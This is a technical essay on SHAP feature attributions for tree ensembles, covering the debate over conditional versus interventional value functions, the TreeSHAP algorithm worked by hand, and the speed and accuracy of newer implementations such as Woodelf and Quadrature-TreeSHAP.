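Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) argue in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* that $v(S)$ should be the best guess at the model's output for someone who knows only the features in $S$. They use the conditional expectation because it is the guess with the smallest expected squared error. They warn that assuming the features are independent can give "very wrong" explanations even of a simple linear model. They concede that the conditional distribution is seldom known, and offer several ways to approximate it. One gives more weight to training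 cases whose values for the known features are closer to those of the case being explained.

Janzing and colleagues reply that the approximation was right and the definition was wrong. They distinguish the patient's real symptoms from the numbers entered into the program. An explanation of the program concerns those numbers, which cause its output. Changing the number for Fever leaves the number for Cough as it was, however closely the two symptoms are related in patients. The interventional value function is the expected output after such a change.

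Both sides offer numerical evidence, but neither set of results can settle which definition is right. Janzing and colleagues tested the two methods on linear models, where they took feature $i$'s true contribution to be its coefficient times its distance from the average, $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$. Interventional SHAP came closer, but that expression is the interventional SHAP value of a linear model, so the test was almost bound to favor it. Aas and colleagues instead measure accuracy against the conditional values. Path-dependent SHAP is inaccurate under either definition. Aas and colleagues find it "potentially highly inaccurate" by the conditional standard, and Liu and colleagues find it inaccurate by the interventional one.

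*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) argues that the choice depends on the purpose. Someone refused a loan wants to know about the bank's particular model, so the explanation should be true to the model. To test this, the researchers trained a linear model to predict defaults, using data from the lending site LendingClub. They ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value and set up to ten of them, one at a time, to the average. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. That is less impressive than it sounds, because in a linear model the interventional value is by definition the change from setting a feature to its average. But the test does show a problem with the other ranking, which directs some applicants to features that the model doesn't use.

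A biologist, by contrast, may care less about a particular model than about finding the genes that affect how patients respond to a drug. Chen and colleagues took real gene measurements from leukemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a Lasso model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional SHAP because it assigned importance to genes the model had dropped.

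Even here, Chen and colleagues got similar results without conditional SHAP by combining interventional SHAP with an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours. They conclude that being true to the model is best for most uses of explanation.

Fairness audits give reasons both for and against conditional SHAP. Sundararajan and Najmi worry that it will make an auditor think a model uses a protected feature when it doesn't. Chen and colleagues see an advantage in the same behavior, because a model can depend on a protected feature indirectly, through others that correlate with it. In their example, a model predicts mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Conditional SHAP gives substantial credit to body mass index, which isn't an input, and less to the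 features that are. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor can find stand-ins for a protected feature by checking the correlations. An auditor who does this doesn't need an attribution that mixes direct and indirect dependence.

The main objection to interventional SHAP is that it runs the model on unrealistic cases. It may combine one applicant's age of 25 with another's 30 years of work experience. No training case looks like this, so the forest's output depends on whichever leaves the combination happens to reach, and that output goes into the explanation of a real applicant.

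How serious this is depends on what one wants to know. Suppose that fever and cough always occurred together, and that one model output 80 for patients with a fever, a second for patients with a cough, and a third only for patients with both. The three models would make identical predictions for every real patient. Conditional SHAP would give each symptom 20 points in all three. Interventional SHAP would give all 40 points to fever in the first model, all 40 to cough in the second, and 20 to each in the third. These differences come entirely from the models' outputs for patients with only one symptom, who don't exist in this example. A developer has good reason to care about them, because a new illness might cause fever without a cough and the models would then disagree, but they matter less to a clinician who sees only the usual patients.

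*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) offers a compromise. It multiplies the model's output by the probability of the case, so that unrealistic cases count for little. The drawback is that the attributions add up to a difference in these weighted outputs rather than to the prediction the operator sees. A feature that the model ignores can also get credit if it affects how probable the case is.

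The word "interventional" can mislead, because the intervention is on the model's inputs, not on the patient. A person who takes up smoking may well develop a cough, but interventional SHAP changes the smoking input without changing the cough input. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) reserves "causal" for attributions that include such effects, which requires knowing what causes what in the real world. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) uses "interventional" for this real-world version and "marginal" for the SHAP software's interventional version. It also argues that the differences between the distributions are "in no sense normative", since each suits a different kind of question.

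The interventional version seems better for an operator who asks why the forest gave a patient a high score, because it credits only inputs that can change the score. Researchers haven't settled on it, however, and *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) still describes the conditional version as standard.

### The setting in the shap library

Most users never make this choice deliberately. In the Python library shap, the tree explainer's *feature_perturbation* setting has three options: "interventional", "tree_path_dependent" and "auto". According to the SHAP documentation, the default since version 0.47 has been "auto", which selects interventional SHAP if the user supplies background data and path-dependent SHAP if not. The previous default was "interventional". Janzing and colleagues mention the change to that default, and the documentation cites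 their paper in support of it.

None of the three options computes conditional SHAP, although the documentation still introduces the setting by describing SHAP values as relying on conditional expectations. Users who want the conditional version need other software, such as shapr, the R package from Aas and colleagues.

*shap.TreeExplainer(forest)* gives path-dependent values and *shap.TreeExplainer(forest, background)* gives interventional ones. For the Fever-first tree, the path-dependent values for the two symptoms are 36 and 12 points, while the interventional values, with a representative background sample, are 24 each. Both sets add up to 48 points, so checking that the attributions match the prediction won't show which set the analyst has. The documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 random background cases, and the run time grows in proportion to their number.

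## How the tree explainer avoids listing every subset of features

The Shapley formula sums over every subset of features, and 30 features have more than a billion subsets. The tree explainer avoids listing them by using TreeSHAP, an algorithm that Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles*. When a user supplies no background data, TreeSHAP computes path-dependent SHAP values. Apart from rounding, these are the same values the full sum would give, because TreeSHAP doesn't sample or approximate, but they still have the flaws of path-dependent values when features are correlated.

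### The slow recursion

The obvious method finds $v(S)$ for one subset $S$ at a time, using the cover-weighted averages that define path-dependent SHAP. A program can do this by sending a weight of 1 down from the root, dividing it by cover at each split on an unknown feature, and adding up the leaves' outputs multiplied by the weights that reach them. (C4.5, an older program for growing decision trees, handles missing values in the same way.)

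The running time of this method depends on the number of trees ($T$), the largest number of leaves in any tree ($L$), and the number of features ($M$). A pass through one tree may visit every node, and a tree has just under twice as many nodes as leaves. The program makes a pass through each of the $T$ trees for each of the $2^M$ subsets, so the running time is $O(TL2^M)$, where the $O$ means that the formula ignores constant factors. Each extra feature doubles the time. TreeSHAP replaces $2^M$ with $D^2$, where $D$ is the maximum depth, the number of splits on the longest path from a root to a leaf.

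### One factor per feature

TreeSHAP works leaf by leaf. *Linear TreeShap* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a tree as a set of rules, one per leaf. The only rule in tree A with a non-zero output is "if the patient has a fever and a cough, output 80, otherwise output 0". Exactly one rule applies to any complete case and the others output 0, so the tree's output is the sum of its rules' outputs. Because SHAP values are linear, each feature's SHAP value for the tree is the sum of its SHAP values for the rules. Linearity also lets a program explain a forest one tree at a time.

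A single rule makes a very simple game, because the weight that reaches a leaf is a product with one factor for each feature on the path. If feature $j$ is known, its factor is $o_j$, which is 1 if the patient passes every test of that feature on the way to the leaf and 0 otherwise. If it is unknown, its factor is $z_j$, the share of training cases that went towards the leaf at the split on $j$. For a leaf with output $u$ and a set $P$ of features on its path:

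$$v_{\text{leaf}}(S) = u \prod_{j \in P \cap S} o_j \prod_{j \in P \setminus S} z_j$$

*Fast TreeSHAP* (Yang, 2021) derives TreeSHAP from this formula. The formula doesn't involve features off the path, so the program can ignore them. Yang proves this by pairing each subset that lacks an irrelevant feature with the same subset plus that feature. Any other feature makes the same marginal contribution in both cases, and the two Shapley weights add up to the weight in a game without the irrelevant feature. Equivalently, removing one feature from a random ordering leaves the others in random order. A leaf at depth 20 therefore involves at most $2^{20}$ subsets, about a million, even if the forest has 30 features.

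A million subsets per leaf is still far too many. But all subsets of the same size have the same Shapley weight, so the program needs only the total for each size. It can get these totals by multiplying out a polynomial with one bracket per feature:

$$\prod_{j \in P} (z_j + o_j\,y)$$

Taking $z_j$ from a bracket leaves feature $j$ unknown, and taking $o_j\,y$ makes it known. The coefficient of $y^k$ is therefore the total over all subsets with $k$ known features. Suppose a path has three features, the patient passes all the tests, and each split divided the training cases in half. The polynomial is

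$$\left(\tfrac12 + y\right)^3 = \tfrac18 + \tfrac34\,y + \tfrac32\,y^2 + y^3$$

With three features, four totals replace eight subsets. With 20 features, 21 totals replace 1,048,576 subsets. The program computes the totals by multiplying in one bracket at a time, so it never has to list the subsets.

A single running total for all the sizes would be simpler still, but Lundberg and colleagues explain that it would make the correct weighting impossible. In a game with three features, the weight is 1/3 for joining the empty set and 1/6 for joining a particular set of one. Suppose the total is 3/4. If it all comes from the empty set, the weighted result is 1/4. If 1/4 comes from the empty set and 1/2 from sets of one, the weighted result is 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6.

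### EXTEND and UNWIND

TreeSHAP goes through the tree from the root to every leaf, keeping a list of the features used in splits on the current path. The EXTEND procedure adds a feature to the list, and the UNWIND procedure removes one.

Each entry in the list stores a feature, its $z$, its $o$, and a number $w$. The $w$ corresponds to a subset size, not to the feature stored beside it. The first $w$ is for subsets of size 0, the second is for subsets of size 1, and so on. Since subsets of $n$ features come in $n+1$ sizes, the list begins with a dummy entry to make room for the extra $w$.

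Each $w_s$ is the total for subsets of size $s$, already multiplied by a Shapley weight. When the list holds $n$ features and the program reaches a split on a new one, EXTEND computes the new numbers from the old:

$$w'_s = z\,w_s\,\frac{n+1-s}{n+2} + o\,w_{s-1}\,\frac{s}{n+2}$$

If a subset of size $s$ leaves out the new feature, it was already of size $s$ and gains a factor of $z$. If it includes the new feature, it previously had $s-1$ members and gains a factor of $o$. The fractions adjust the Shapley weights for the longer list. EXTEND does this once for each branch, because $z$ and $o$ depend on the branch. It works on a copy of the list, so changes made in the left branch don't affect the right one.

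At a leaf, the program takes each feature $i$ on the path in turn, uses UNWIND to remove it from the list, and adds this amount to the feature's SHAP value:

$$u\,(o_i - z_i) \sum_s w_s$$

The sum is the share of the weight that passes the other features' tests, averaged over all feature orders. The difference $o_i - z_i$ is the change in $i$'s own factor when $i$ becomes known.

UNWIND solves EXTEND's equation backwards. The largest subset contains every feature, so its $w$ came entirely from the $o$ term. Dividing that $w$ by $o$ and the fraction gives the old $w$ for the size below. UNWIND then subtracts this old $w$'s contribution to the next $w$ and continues down the list. If $o$ is 0, only the $z$ term contributed, so division alone recovers each old $w$. UNWIND can remove any feature, not just the last one added, because the order in which EXTEND adds features doesn't affect the result.

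### Tree A by hand

The patient has both symptoms, and each split in tree A divided its training cases in half. On the path to the 80% leaf, both Fever and Cough therefore have $z = 1/2$ and $o = 1$. These are the values of $w$ along the way:

| Step | Size 0 | Size 1 | Size 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | | |
| EXTEND with Fever | 1/4 | 1/2 | |
| EXTEND with Cough | 1/12 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| UNWIND Fever | 1/4 | 1/2 | |

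After the second EXTEND, the unweighted totals are 1/4, 1 and 1, the coefficients of $(1/2 + y)^2$. The path has only two features, but the weights are those of a three-feature game, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3, so that removing Fever leaves a list for Cough alone with the weights of a two-feature game. These are the right weights for Fever joining before or after Cough.

The numbers in the last row add up to 3/4. This is the average share of the weight that passes the Cough test, since half passes if Fever joins first and all of it passes if Fever joins second. Knowing about the fever raises Fever's own factor from 1/2 to 1, an increase of 1/2, so Fever gets 80 × 1/2 × 3/4 = 30 points. The same steps give Cough 30 points, and the other two leaves contribute nothing because they output 0%. These are the same SHAP values that the Shapley formula gave for tree A.

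Tree B shows why the program has to visit leaves that the patient doesn't reach. Its 90% leaf gives each symptom 33.75 points. It also has a 10% leaf for patients with a cough and no fever. Our patient has a fever, so Fever has $o = 0$ at this leaf, and knowing about the fever removes the weight the leaf would otherwise receive. Fever loses 3.75 points and Cough gains 1.25, which brings the totals to the correct 30 and 35. The Saabas method is faster partly because it follows only the patient's path.

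In the pseudocode that Lundberg and colleagues printed in 2018, EXTEND starts the loop one position too low and divides by a number that is one too small. A program that follows it literally gives each symptom in tree A 60 points, so the attributions add up to 120 instead of 60. *GPUTreeShap* (Mitchell, Frank and Holmes, 2020) prints a working version, which the trace above follows.

### When a path tests a feature twice

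Trees often split on the same numerical feature more than once. Suppose a path first tests whether the patient is at most 60 years old, as 60% of the training cases were. Further down, it tests whether the patient is over 40, as a third of the cases at that node were. Age is one feature, so it must have only one entry in the list. If each split had its own entry, the program would count subsets that include the patient's age at one split but not at the other.

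So before calling EXTEND, the program checks whether the feature is already in the list. If it is, UNWIND removes the old entry, the program multiplies the old and new factors, and EXTEND adds the feature again with the products. For a patient aged 50, age now has $z = 0.6 \times 1/3 = 0.2$ and $o = 1$. For a patient aged 70, $o$ is 0 whatever the result of the later test, because the patient failed the earlier one.

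Mitchell and colleagues do the same job in advance by replacing all the tests of a feature on a path with a single range, here from 40 to 60. Doing this in advance suits the graphics processors their code runs on.

The list also stays short because splitting on the same feature again adds nothing to it. In *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026) trained boosted trees up to 20 levels deep on California housing data. The data have only eight features, so no list held more than eight.

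### Checking the result with an integral

There is another way to calculate the same SHAP values, and it needs no list. Let each feature arrive at a random time between 0 and 1. Sorting the features by arrival time puts them in a random order, as the Shapley value requires. If feature $i$ arrives at time $p$, each of the other features has already arrived with probability $p$, independently of the rest. Averaging over $p$ gives $i$'s SHAP value for one leaf:

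$$\phi_i = R\,(q_i - 1)\int_0^1 \prod_{j \in P \setminus \{i\}} (1 - p + p\,q_j)\,dp$$

$R$ is the leaf's contribution when no features are known, and $q_j = o_j / z_j$ is the factor by which learning feature $j$ multiplies it. For the 80% leaf in tree A, $R$ is 80 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 20, and learning about either symptom doubles it, so both factors are 2. Fever gets

$$20 \times (2-1) \times \int_0^1 (1+p)\,dp = 20 \times \tfrac32 = 30$$

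Wettenstein and colleagues prove that this works in general. With $M$ features, the chance that a particular set of $k$ features, and no others, has arrived by time $p$ is $p^k(1-p)^{M-1-k}$. Its integral from 0 to 1 is

$$\frac{k!\,(M-1-k)!}{M!}$$

This is exactly the weight in Shapley's formula. Some newer, faster programs also use the integral to calculate SHAP values directly.

### What the algorithm costs

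At each split, EXTEND goes through a list of at most $D$ features. At each leaf, the program calls UNWIND up to $D$ times, and each call takes up to $D$ steps. The leaves take up most of the running time, which is $O(TLD^2)$ in total. The program needs only $O(D^2 + M)$ memory, enough for one list at each level of the current path and one running total per feature.

Consider a forest of 500 trees with 1,000 leaves each, a depth of 20 and 30 features. Ignoring constant factors, the two methods need

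$$500 \times 1{,}000 \times 20^2 = 2 \times 10^8 \text{ steps}$$

$$500 \times 1{,}000 \times 2^{30} \approx 5 \times 10^{14} \text{ steps}$$

for TreeSHAP and the slow recursion respectively. That is a difference of more than two million times. The timings that Yang reports for forests of depth 16 work out at a little over 200 million of these steps per second on one processor core. At that rate, TreeSHAP would explain one patient in about a second and the slow recursion would take about a month.

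The running time depends on the shape of the trees as well as their size. Lundberg and Lee point out that if the trees are balanced, with all their leaves at about the same depth, the running time falls to $O(TL\log^2 L)$. A balanced tree with 1,000 leaves is 10 levels deep, so a forest of them would need a quarter as many steps as the forest above.

### Why forests take longer than boosted trees

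The best-known timing for TreeSHAP comes from a 2018 paper by Lundberg and colleagues, who explained a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10, with 100 features, in 0.08 seconds. We can't infer much about random forests from this timing because the model came from XGBoost, a library for boosted trees. People usually keep boosted trees small, whereas the full-size trees of a random forest have larger $L$ and $D$.

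Yang's measurements allow a more direct comparison. He trained random forests and XGBoost models on census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Every model had 100 trees, and he varied the maximum depth. The times below are for explaining the predictions for 10,000 people with the original TreeSHAP on a single core, and the leaf counts are totals over all 100 trees.

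| Maximum depth | Forest: leaves | Forest: time | XGBoost: leaves | XGBoost: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,549 | 2.4 s | 1,480 | 2.0 s |
| 8 | 14,004 | 61 s | 7,375 | 24 s |
| 12 | 57,913 | 480 s | 21,085 | 114 s |
| 16 | 140,653 | 1,806 s | 36,287 | 256 s |

At depth 4, the two kinds of model took about the same time. At depth 16, the forest took seven times as long, mostly because it had almost four times as many leaves. On a dataset about superconductors, it took a little over three times as long at the same depth.

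Going from depth 4 to depth 16 multiplies the forest's running time by about 750. Most of the increase comes from the number of leaves, which grows 91-fold. The time per leaf grows about 8-fold, less than the 16-fold suggested by the $D^2$ in the formula, because $D$ is the length of the longest path and many paths end sooner or test the same feature twice.

These forests still had a depth limit, which scikit-learn's default settings don't impose. How much bigger a forest grows without a limit depends on more than the amount of data. Yang's largest dataset, with 325,834 records covering seven crops, produced the smallest of his four forests at depth 16. That forest had 51,195 leaves, and explaining 10,000 cases took 552 seconds. I suspect the crops are easy to tell apart, so the leaves become pure early and the trees stop growing.

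An operator who looks at one case at a time will hardly notice the computing time, since even the depth-16 census forest takes only 0.18 seconds per person. It matters to someone who wants to explain a whole population. Yang, who worked at LinkedIn, describes a forest of 400 trees with a maximum depth of 12 that scores 20 million members every week. He estimates that explaining all those scores with the original TreeSHAP would take almost 15 hours on a 100-core server, much longer than producing them.

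Very deep trees can also make the results inaccurate. UNWIND repeatedly subtracts numbers of similar size, which magnifies rounding errors, and the errors build up over the leaves. Wettenstein and colleagues tested this with XGBoost models trained on small images of clothing with 784 features each. Beyond a depth of 32, TreeSHAP became unstable, and its attributions no longer added up to the prediction. A forest with no depth limit and many features could have paths that long, though instability may begin at a different depth in software that stores more digits. Users can quickly detect the problem by checking whether the base value plus the attributions equals the forest's output.

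## Background data, faster algorithms and forests that vote

When a user supplies background data, the tree explainer runs a different algorithm, interventional TreeSHAP. It compares the patient with one background row at a time, which simplifies the calculation at each leaf enough to make EXTEND and UNWIND unnecessary. Lundberg and colleagues published the algorithm without a proof that it works, and Laberge and Pequignot later supplied one.

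### One patient and one background row

With a single background row, every record the program has to consider is a mixture of two people. Each feature has either the patient's value or the background row's value. A record passes a split if it goes towards the leaf in question, so there are four possibilities at each split on the path:

- Both records pass, so the split makes no difference.
- Neither passes, so no mixture can reach the leaf.
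- Only the patient passes, so a mixture can reach the leaf only if it takes this feature from the patient.
- Only the background row passes, so a mixture can reach the leaf only if it takes this feature from the background row.

A path that tests a feature twice can also rule out every mixture. Suppose a leaf is for people aged 56 to 60, the patient is 50 and the person in the background row is 70. The patient passes the test for being at most 60 but fails the test for being over 55, and the background row does the reverse. A mixture takes its age from one of them, so it always fails one of the tests.

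To reach any other leaf, a mixture must take some number $a$ of features from the patient and some number $b$ from the background row. The remaining features don't matter. We can start with the background row and switch its features to the patient's values one at a time, in random order. The mixture reaches the leaf when the last of the $a$ features switches, if none of the $b$ features has switched yet. It leaves when the first of the $b$ features switches.

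A feature that must come from the patient therefore gets credit for the leaf's output $u$ only if it switches last among the $a$ features and before all the $b$ features. This happens in $(a-1)!\,b!$ of the $(a+b)!$ possible orders, so the feature's SHAP value for the leaf is

$$\phi_i = u\,\frac{(a-1)!\,b!}{(a+b)!}$$

A feature that must come from the background row loses credit when it takes the mixture away from the leaf:

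$$\phi_i = -u\,\frac{a!\,(b-1)!}{(a+b)!}$$

The 10% leaf in tree B is for patients with a cough and no fever. Suppose the usual patient, who has both symptoms, is compared with a background patient who has neither. A mixture reaches this leaf only if Cough comes from the patient and Fever from the background row, so $a$ and $b$ are both 1. Cough gets 10 × 1/2 = 5 points and Fever loses 5. At the 90% leaf, both features must come from the patient, so $a$ is 2, $b$ is 0 and each symptom gets 45 points. The totals are 40 for Fever and 50 for Cough.

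Repeating this for each kind of background patient gives tree B's interventional SHAP values:

| Background patient | Fever | Cough | Difference to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither symptom | 40 | 50 | 90 |
| only a fever | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| only a cough | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| both symptoms | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 30 | 35 | 65 |

The averages are the same 30 and 35 that the Shapley formula gave.

The program doesn't have to visit every leaf. If both records go the same way at a split, it follows them and ignores the other branch. If they go different ways, it explores both branches, unless an earlier split on the same feature has settled which record supplies the value. In a balanced tree with 1,024 leaves, if the records separate at half the splits and no path tests a feature twice, the program reaches about 58 leaves on average.

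Laberge and Pequignot's version updates every relevant feature at each leaf. The shap library avoids these updates by passing the contributions back up the tree. Its running time for one background row is therefore at most proportional to the number of nodes, without the $D^2$ factor of path-dependent TreeSHAP.

### How many background rows to use

The time saving disappears as the background grows, because the program repeats the process for every background row. Nadel and Wettenstein (2025), in *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic*, timed shap on a fraud-detection model with 100 XGBoost trees of depth 6. Computing path-dependent values for 472,432 transactions took 151 seconds. They estimated that interventional values with 118,108 background rows would take 10 days, or about 7 seconds per background row. At that rate, about 20 background rows take as long as the path-dependent calculation,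 and 100 take 12 minutes. The interventional method should compare better on a deep forest, where the $D^2$ factor makes path-dependent values slower to compute.

Few users need as many as 118,108 background rows. SHAP's documentation suggests 100 to 1,000, and the documentation of Alibi, another explanation library, says that a couple of hundred are usually accurate enough if they represent the whole population well.

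The number of background patients needed depends on how precise the SHAP values have to be. In the two-tree forest, Cough's SHAP value is only 2.5 points higher than Fever's, but Fever's attributions range from 0 to 80 across individual background patients, and Cough's from 0 to 85. With 100 background patients drawn at random from a large population, Fever would rank above Cough about a third of the time. With 1,000, it would do so about 9% of the time. An operator may not care which of two nearly equal features ranks first, but a lender that must name the main reasons for a rejection might.

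According to SHAP's documentation, the component that holds the background data keeps at most 100 rows by default and samples from larger datasets, so users who supply 1,000 rows may not get the benefit of them. Nadel and Wettenstein report that shap uses the first 100 rows instead, which would be worse if the data were sorted, for example by date. However, code quoted in a GitHub discussion does call a sampling function. A user in that discussion complained in 2024 that the tree explainer kept cutting the background to 100 rows whatever they tried, although a maintainer had pointed to a workaround. Since version 0.52, shap has logged a message when it takes a sample, according to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026), but Python hides messages of that level by default.

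The number of rows in the explainer's *data* attribute should show whether this has happened. In any version of the software, a user can get around the limit by dividing 1,000 rows into ten groups of 100, running the explainer once with each group and averaging the ten sets of results. Because interventional SHAP values are averages over the background rows, the answer is exactly the same as with all 1,000 rows at once.

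### Separating the background from the cases

With $n$ cases and $m$ background rows, interventional TreeSHAP makes $n \times m$ comparisons. Many are redundant, because a leaf's contribution depends only on which of the tests leading to it the case passes and which the background row passes. A leaf six levels down has six such tests, so each case or background row has one of only 64 possible patterns of passes and failures.

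Woodelf, Nadel and Wettenstein's program, uses this. For each leaf, it counts how many background rows have each pattern. It works out the average contribution for every pattern a patient might have and stores these in a table. To explain a patient's prediction, it finds her pattern at each leaf and looks up the contribution. The program never compares a patient with a background row directly, so its running time depends on $n + m$ instead of $n \times m$. An earlier program, PLTreeShap, was the first to do this. Woodelf can also produce path-dependent values by using the tree's cover to estimate how common each pattern is.

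These times are for the fraud model. Nadel and Wettenstein ran all the programs on Google's Colab service without parallel processing on the CPU.

| Program | Hardware | Path-dependent | Interventional |
|---|---|---|---|
| shap | CPU | 151 s | 10 days (estimate) |
| FastTreeSHAP v2 | CPU | 16 s | |
| PLTreeShap | CPU | | 245 s |
| GPUTreeShap | A100 GPU | 0.9 s | 14 hours (estimate) |
| Woodelf | CPU | 6 s | 12 s |
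| Woodelf | A100 GPU | 3.3 s | 10 s |

The large background set exaggerates Woodelf's advantage over shap. But even with 100 background rows, shap would need about 12 minutes, while Woodelf finished in 12 seconds with all 118,108. On a network-intrusion dataset with three million cases and nearly five million background rows, shap would take an estimated eight years, while Woodelf took 162 seconds on the CPU.

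Deep trees are a problem for this approach because each extra level doubles the number of patterns. Woodelf must process pairs of patterns, one for the patient and one for the background row. It can skip pairs in which both records fail the same test, so the number of pairs triples with each level instead of quadrupling. A leaf at depth 6 has 729 pairs, and a leaf at depth 16 has 43 million. Nadel and Wettenstein acknowledge that shap and PLTreeShap may be faster on very deep trees or small datasets, although PLTreeShap's computation also grows exponentially with depth.

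FastTreeSHAP, by Yang, has two versions, both of which compute path-dependent values. The first is about 1.5 times as fast as the original TreeSHAP and has no exponential step. The second is two to three times as fast, and even faster on the fraud data, but it depends on tables that double in size with each level of tree depth. Ignoring constant factors, building the tables saves time overall only after $2^D/(D-1)$ cases, where $D$ is the tree depth. That is about 4,400 cases at depth 16 and 37 million at depth 30.

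### Reducing the cost of depth

Other programs reduce the $D^2$ in TreeSHAP's running time without building large tables. Linear TreeShap, by Yu and colleagues, combines the polynomials of the leaves below a split before applying the Shapley weights, so it applies them once per split instead of once per feature at every leaf. This reduces the running time for one tree from $O(LD^2)$ to $O(LD)$.

Linear TreeShap's results can be badly wrong. It stores each polynomial as its values at certain points and must solve a system of equations to recover the coefficients. Li, Yu and Low (2026) show in *TreeGrad-Ranker* that solving this system can magnify rounding errors more than 100,000 times at depth 20, and that the problem grows exponentially with depth. In their tests, Linear TreeShap's error was up to $10^{15}$ times that of their own method, TreeGrad-Shap. The ratio is probably this large partly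 because TreeGrad-Shap's errors are tiny.

TreeGrad-Shap computes the integral from the previous section, in which each feature arrives at a random time $p$ between 0 and 1. It uses Gauss–Legendre quadrature, which adds up the polynomial's values at a few chosen points, each multiplied by a fixed weight. With $n$ points, the result is exact for any polynomial of degree up to $2n-1$. The polynomial for the 80% leaf in tree A is $1+p$, so one point is enough. At $p = 1/2$ it equals 3/2, and 20 × 3/2 = 30, which is the correct SHAP value for Fever.

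A path with $d$ different features gives a polynomial of degree at most $d-1$, so half as many points as features are enough. TreeGrad-Shap sets the number of points to suit the tree. Its running time is also $O(LD)$.

Quadrature-TreeSHAP, by Wettenstein and colleagues, always uses eight points, which gives exact results for paths with up to 16 different features. Results for longer paths are approximate, but in their tests the error was too small to show up in the single-precision numbers the program returns. Using a fixed number of points removes the extra factor for depth from the running time, although deeper trees still take longer if they have more nodes. The fixed number also suits processors that apply one instruction to several numbers at once.

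Both quadrature methods avoid the subtractions that make UNWIND inaccurate, because they multiply positive numbers at each point. Quadrature-TreeSHAP stayed accurate on the clothing-image models for which TreeSHAP became unstable beyond depth 32.

Wettenstein and colleagues compared Quadrature-TreeSHAP with TreeSHAP on 12 XGBoost models, using an Intel Xeon processor. Quadrature-TreeSHAP was between 1.06 and 10.6 times as fast, with a median of 3.8. The model closest in size to a random forest was trained on the California housing data and had 1,000 trees averaging 3,700 leaves each. For that model, explaining 1,000 cases took 29 seconds with TreeSHAP and 7.7 with Quadrature-TreeSHAP.

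All the methods in this group compute path-dependent values, so better arithmetic doesn't cure their problems with correlated features.

### What works on a deep forest

Another way to save time is to process many paths at once. GPUTreeShap, by Mitchell and colleagues, does this by giving each path from root to leaf to a graphics processor as a separate job. On the fraud data, it computed path-dependent values more than 160 times as fast as shap, but shap was running without parallel processing. Wettenstein and colleagues found a smaller advantage over XGBoost's CPU code, with a V100 GPU running 3.5 to 5 times as fast on their four largest groups of trees and slower on some of the small models. Quadrature-TreeSHAP was faster still on the same GPU, taking 2.7 seconds on the large housing model compared with 8.4 seconds for GPUTreeShap.

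GPUTreeShap doesn't support trees deeper than 32 levels. A scikit-learn forest with default settings can exceed this, and can easily be too deep for Woodelf, PLTreeShap or the second version of FastTreeSHAP. Most published timings don't show the problem because they come from XGBoost models, whose trees are often only six levels deep. Li and colleagues trained their trees with scikit-learn, but they tested single decision trees rather than forests.

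For a forest with no depth limit, the remaining options are the quadrature methods for path-dependent values and ordinary interventional TreeSHAP with a modest background dataset. The interventional algorithm has no exponential step, and it computes leaf weights directly from a formula, which avoids UNWIND's rounding errors. If neither option is fast enough, limiting tree depth speeds up every method but changes the model.

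Software packages differ in which of these they offer. XGBoost has adopted Quadrature-TreeSHAP. The shap package passes path-dependent calculations for XGBoost models to XGBoost's own code, so its users benefit too, but not when they explain a scikit-learn forest. The Python package shapiq accepts scikit-learn forests and uses Quadrature-TreeSHAP for all path-dependent values. For interventional values, it has its own algorithm and can hand large jobs to Woodelf. Its interventional explainer divides each tree's output by the number of trees, as a soft vote requires. NVIDIA's RAPIDS includes a tree explainer that runs on graphics processors, and its documentation demonstrates the explainer on a random forest. In R, the treeshap package computes path-dependent values for forests made with randomForest or ranger.

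### Averages, votes and class labels

Explaining each tree separately and averaging the results works for the forest's score but generally not for its class label, because the forest chooses the label only after combining the trees' outputs.

In the two-tree forest, the soft vote gives Fever 30 points and Cough 32.5. With a hard vote, the forest outputs 100% for patients with both symptoms and 0% for everyone else, so the base value is 25%. Knowing that a patient has one of the symptoms raises this to 50%, and knowing that the patient has both raises it to 100%. Each symptom therefore contributes 25 points if it is added first and 50 if it is added second, for an average of 37.5. Cough no longer gets more credit than Fever because tree B's 10% leaf now counts as a vote against disease.

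TreeSHAP could still compute these values because the two trees vote the same way on every patient. The label therefore equals the share of votes, which is an average of zeros and ones. In most forests the trees sometimes disagree, and explanations of the label and of the share of votes can then be very different.

Suppose a forest has three trees. Two of them vote for fraud if a payment is foreign, and the third votes for fraud if it was made at night. Compare a foreign payment at night, which gets all three votes, with a domestic payment during the day, which gets none. If the payoff is the share of votes, the foreign origin gets two-thirds of the credit and the time of day gets one-third. If the payoff is the label, the foreign origin gets all the credit, because a foreign payment gets at least two votes and a domestic one gets at most one, whatever the time of day. An analyst who sees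 only the label and an explanation of the vote share would wrongly conclude that the time of day contributed to the label.

Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* that computing SHAP values directly for a forest's predicted label is NP-hard. This means that no algorithm can do it in polynomial time for every forest unless P = NP. The result holds even with a single background row, a case that interventional TreeSHAP handles easily for averaged outputs.

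Their proof turns a known hard problem, 3-SAT, into a forest. A 3-SAT puzzle has a set of true-or-false variables and a list of conditions, each of which requires at least one of three statements about the variables to hold. The task is to decide whether any assignment of values satisfies all the conditions. In the forest, each variable is a feature, and one extra feature acts as a switch. For $m$ conditions, the forest has $m$ trees that each vote yes if their condition holds and the switch is on, plus $m-1$ trees that always vote no.

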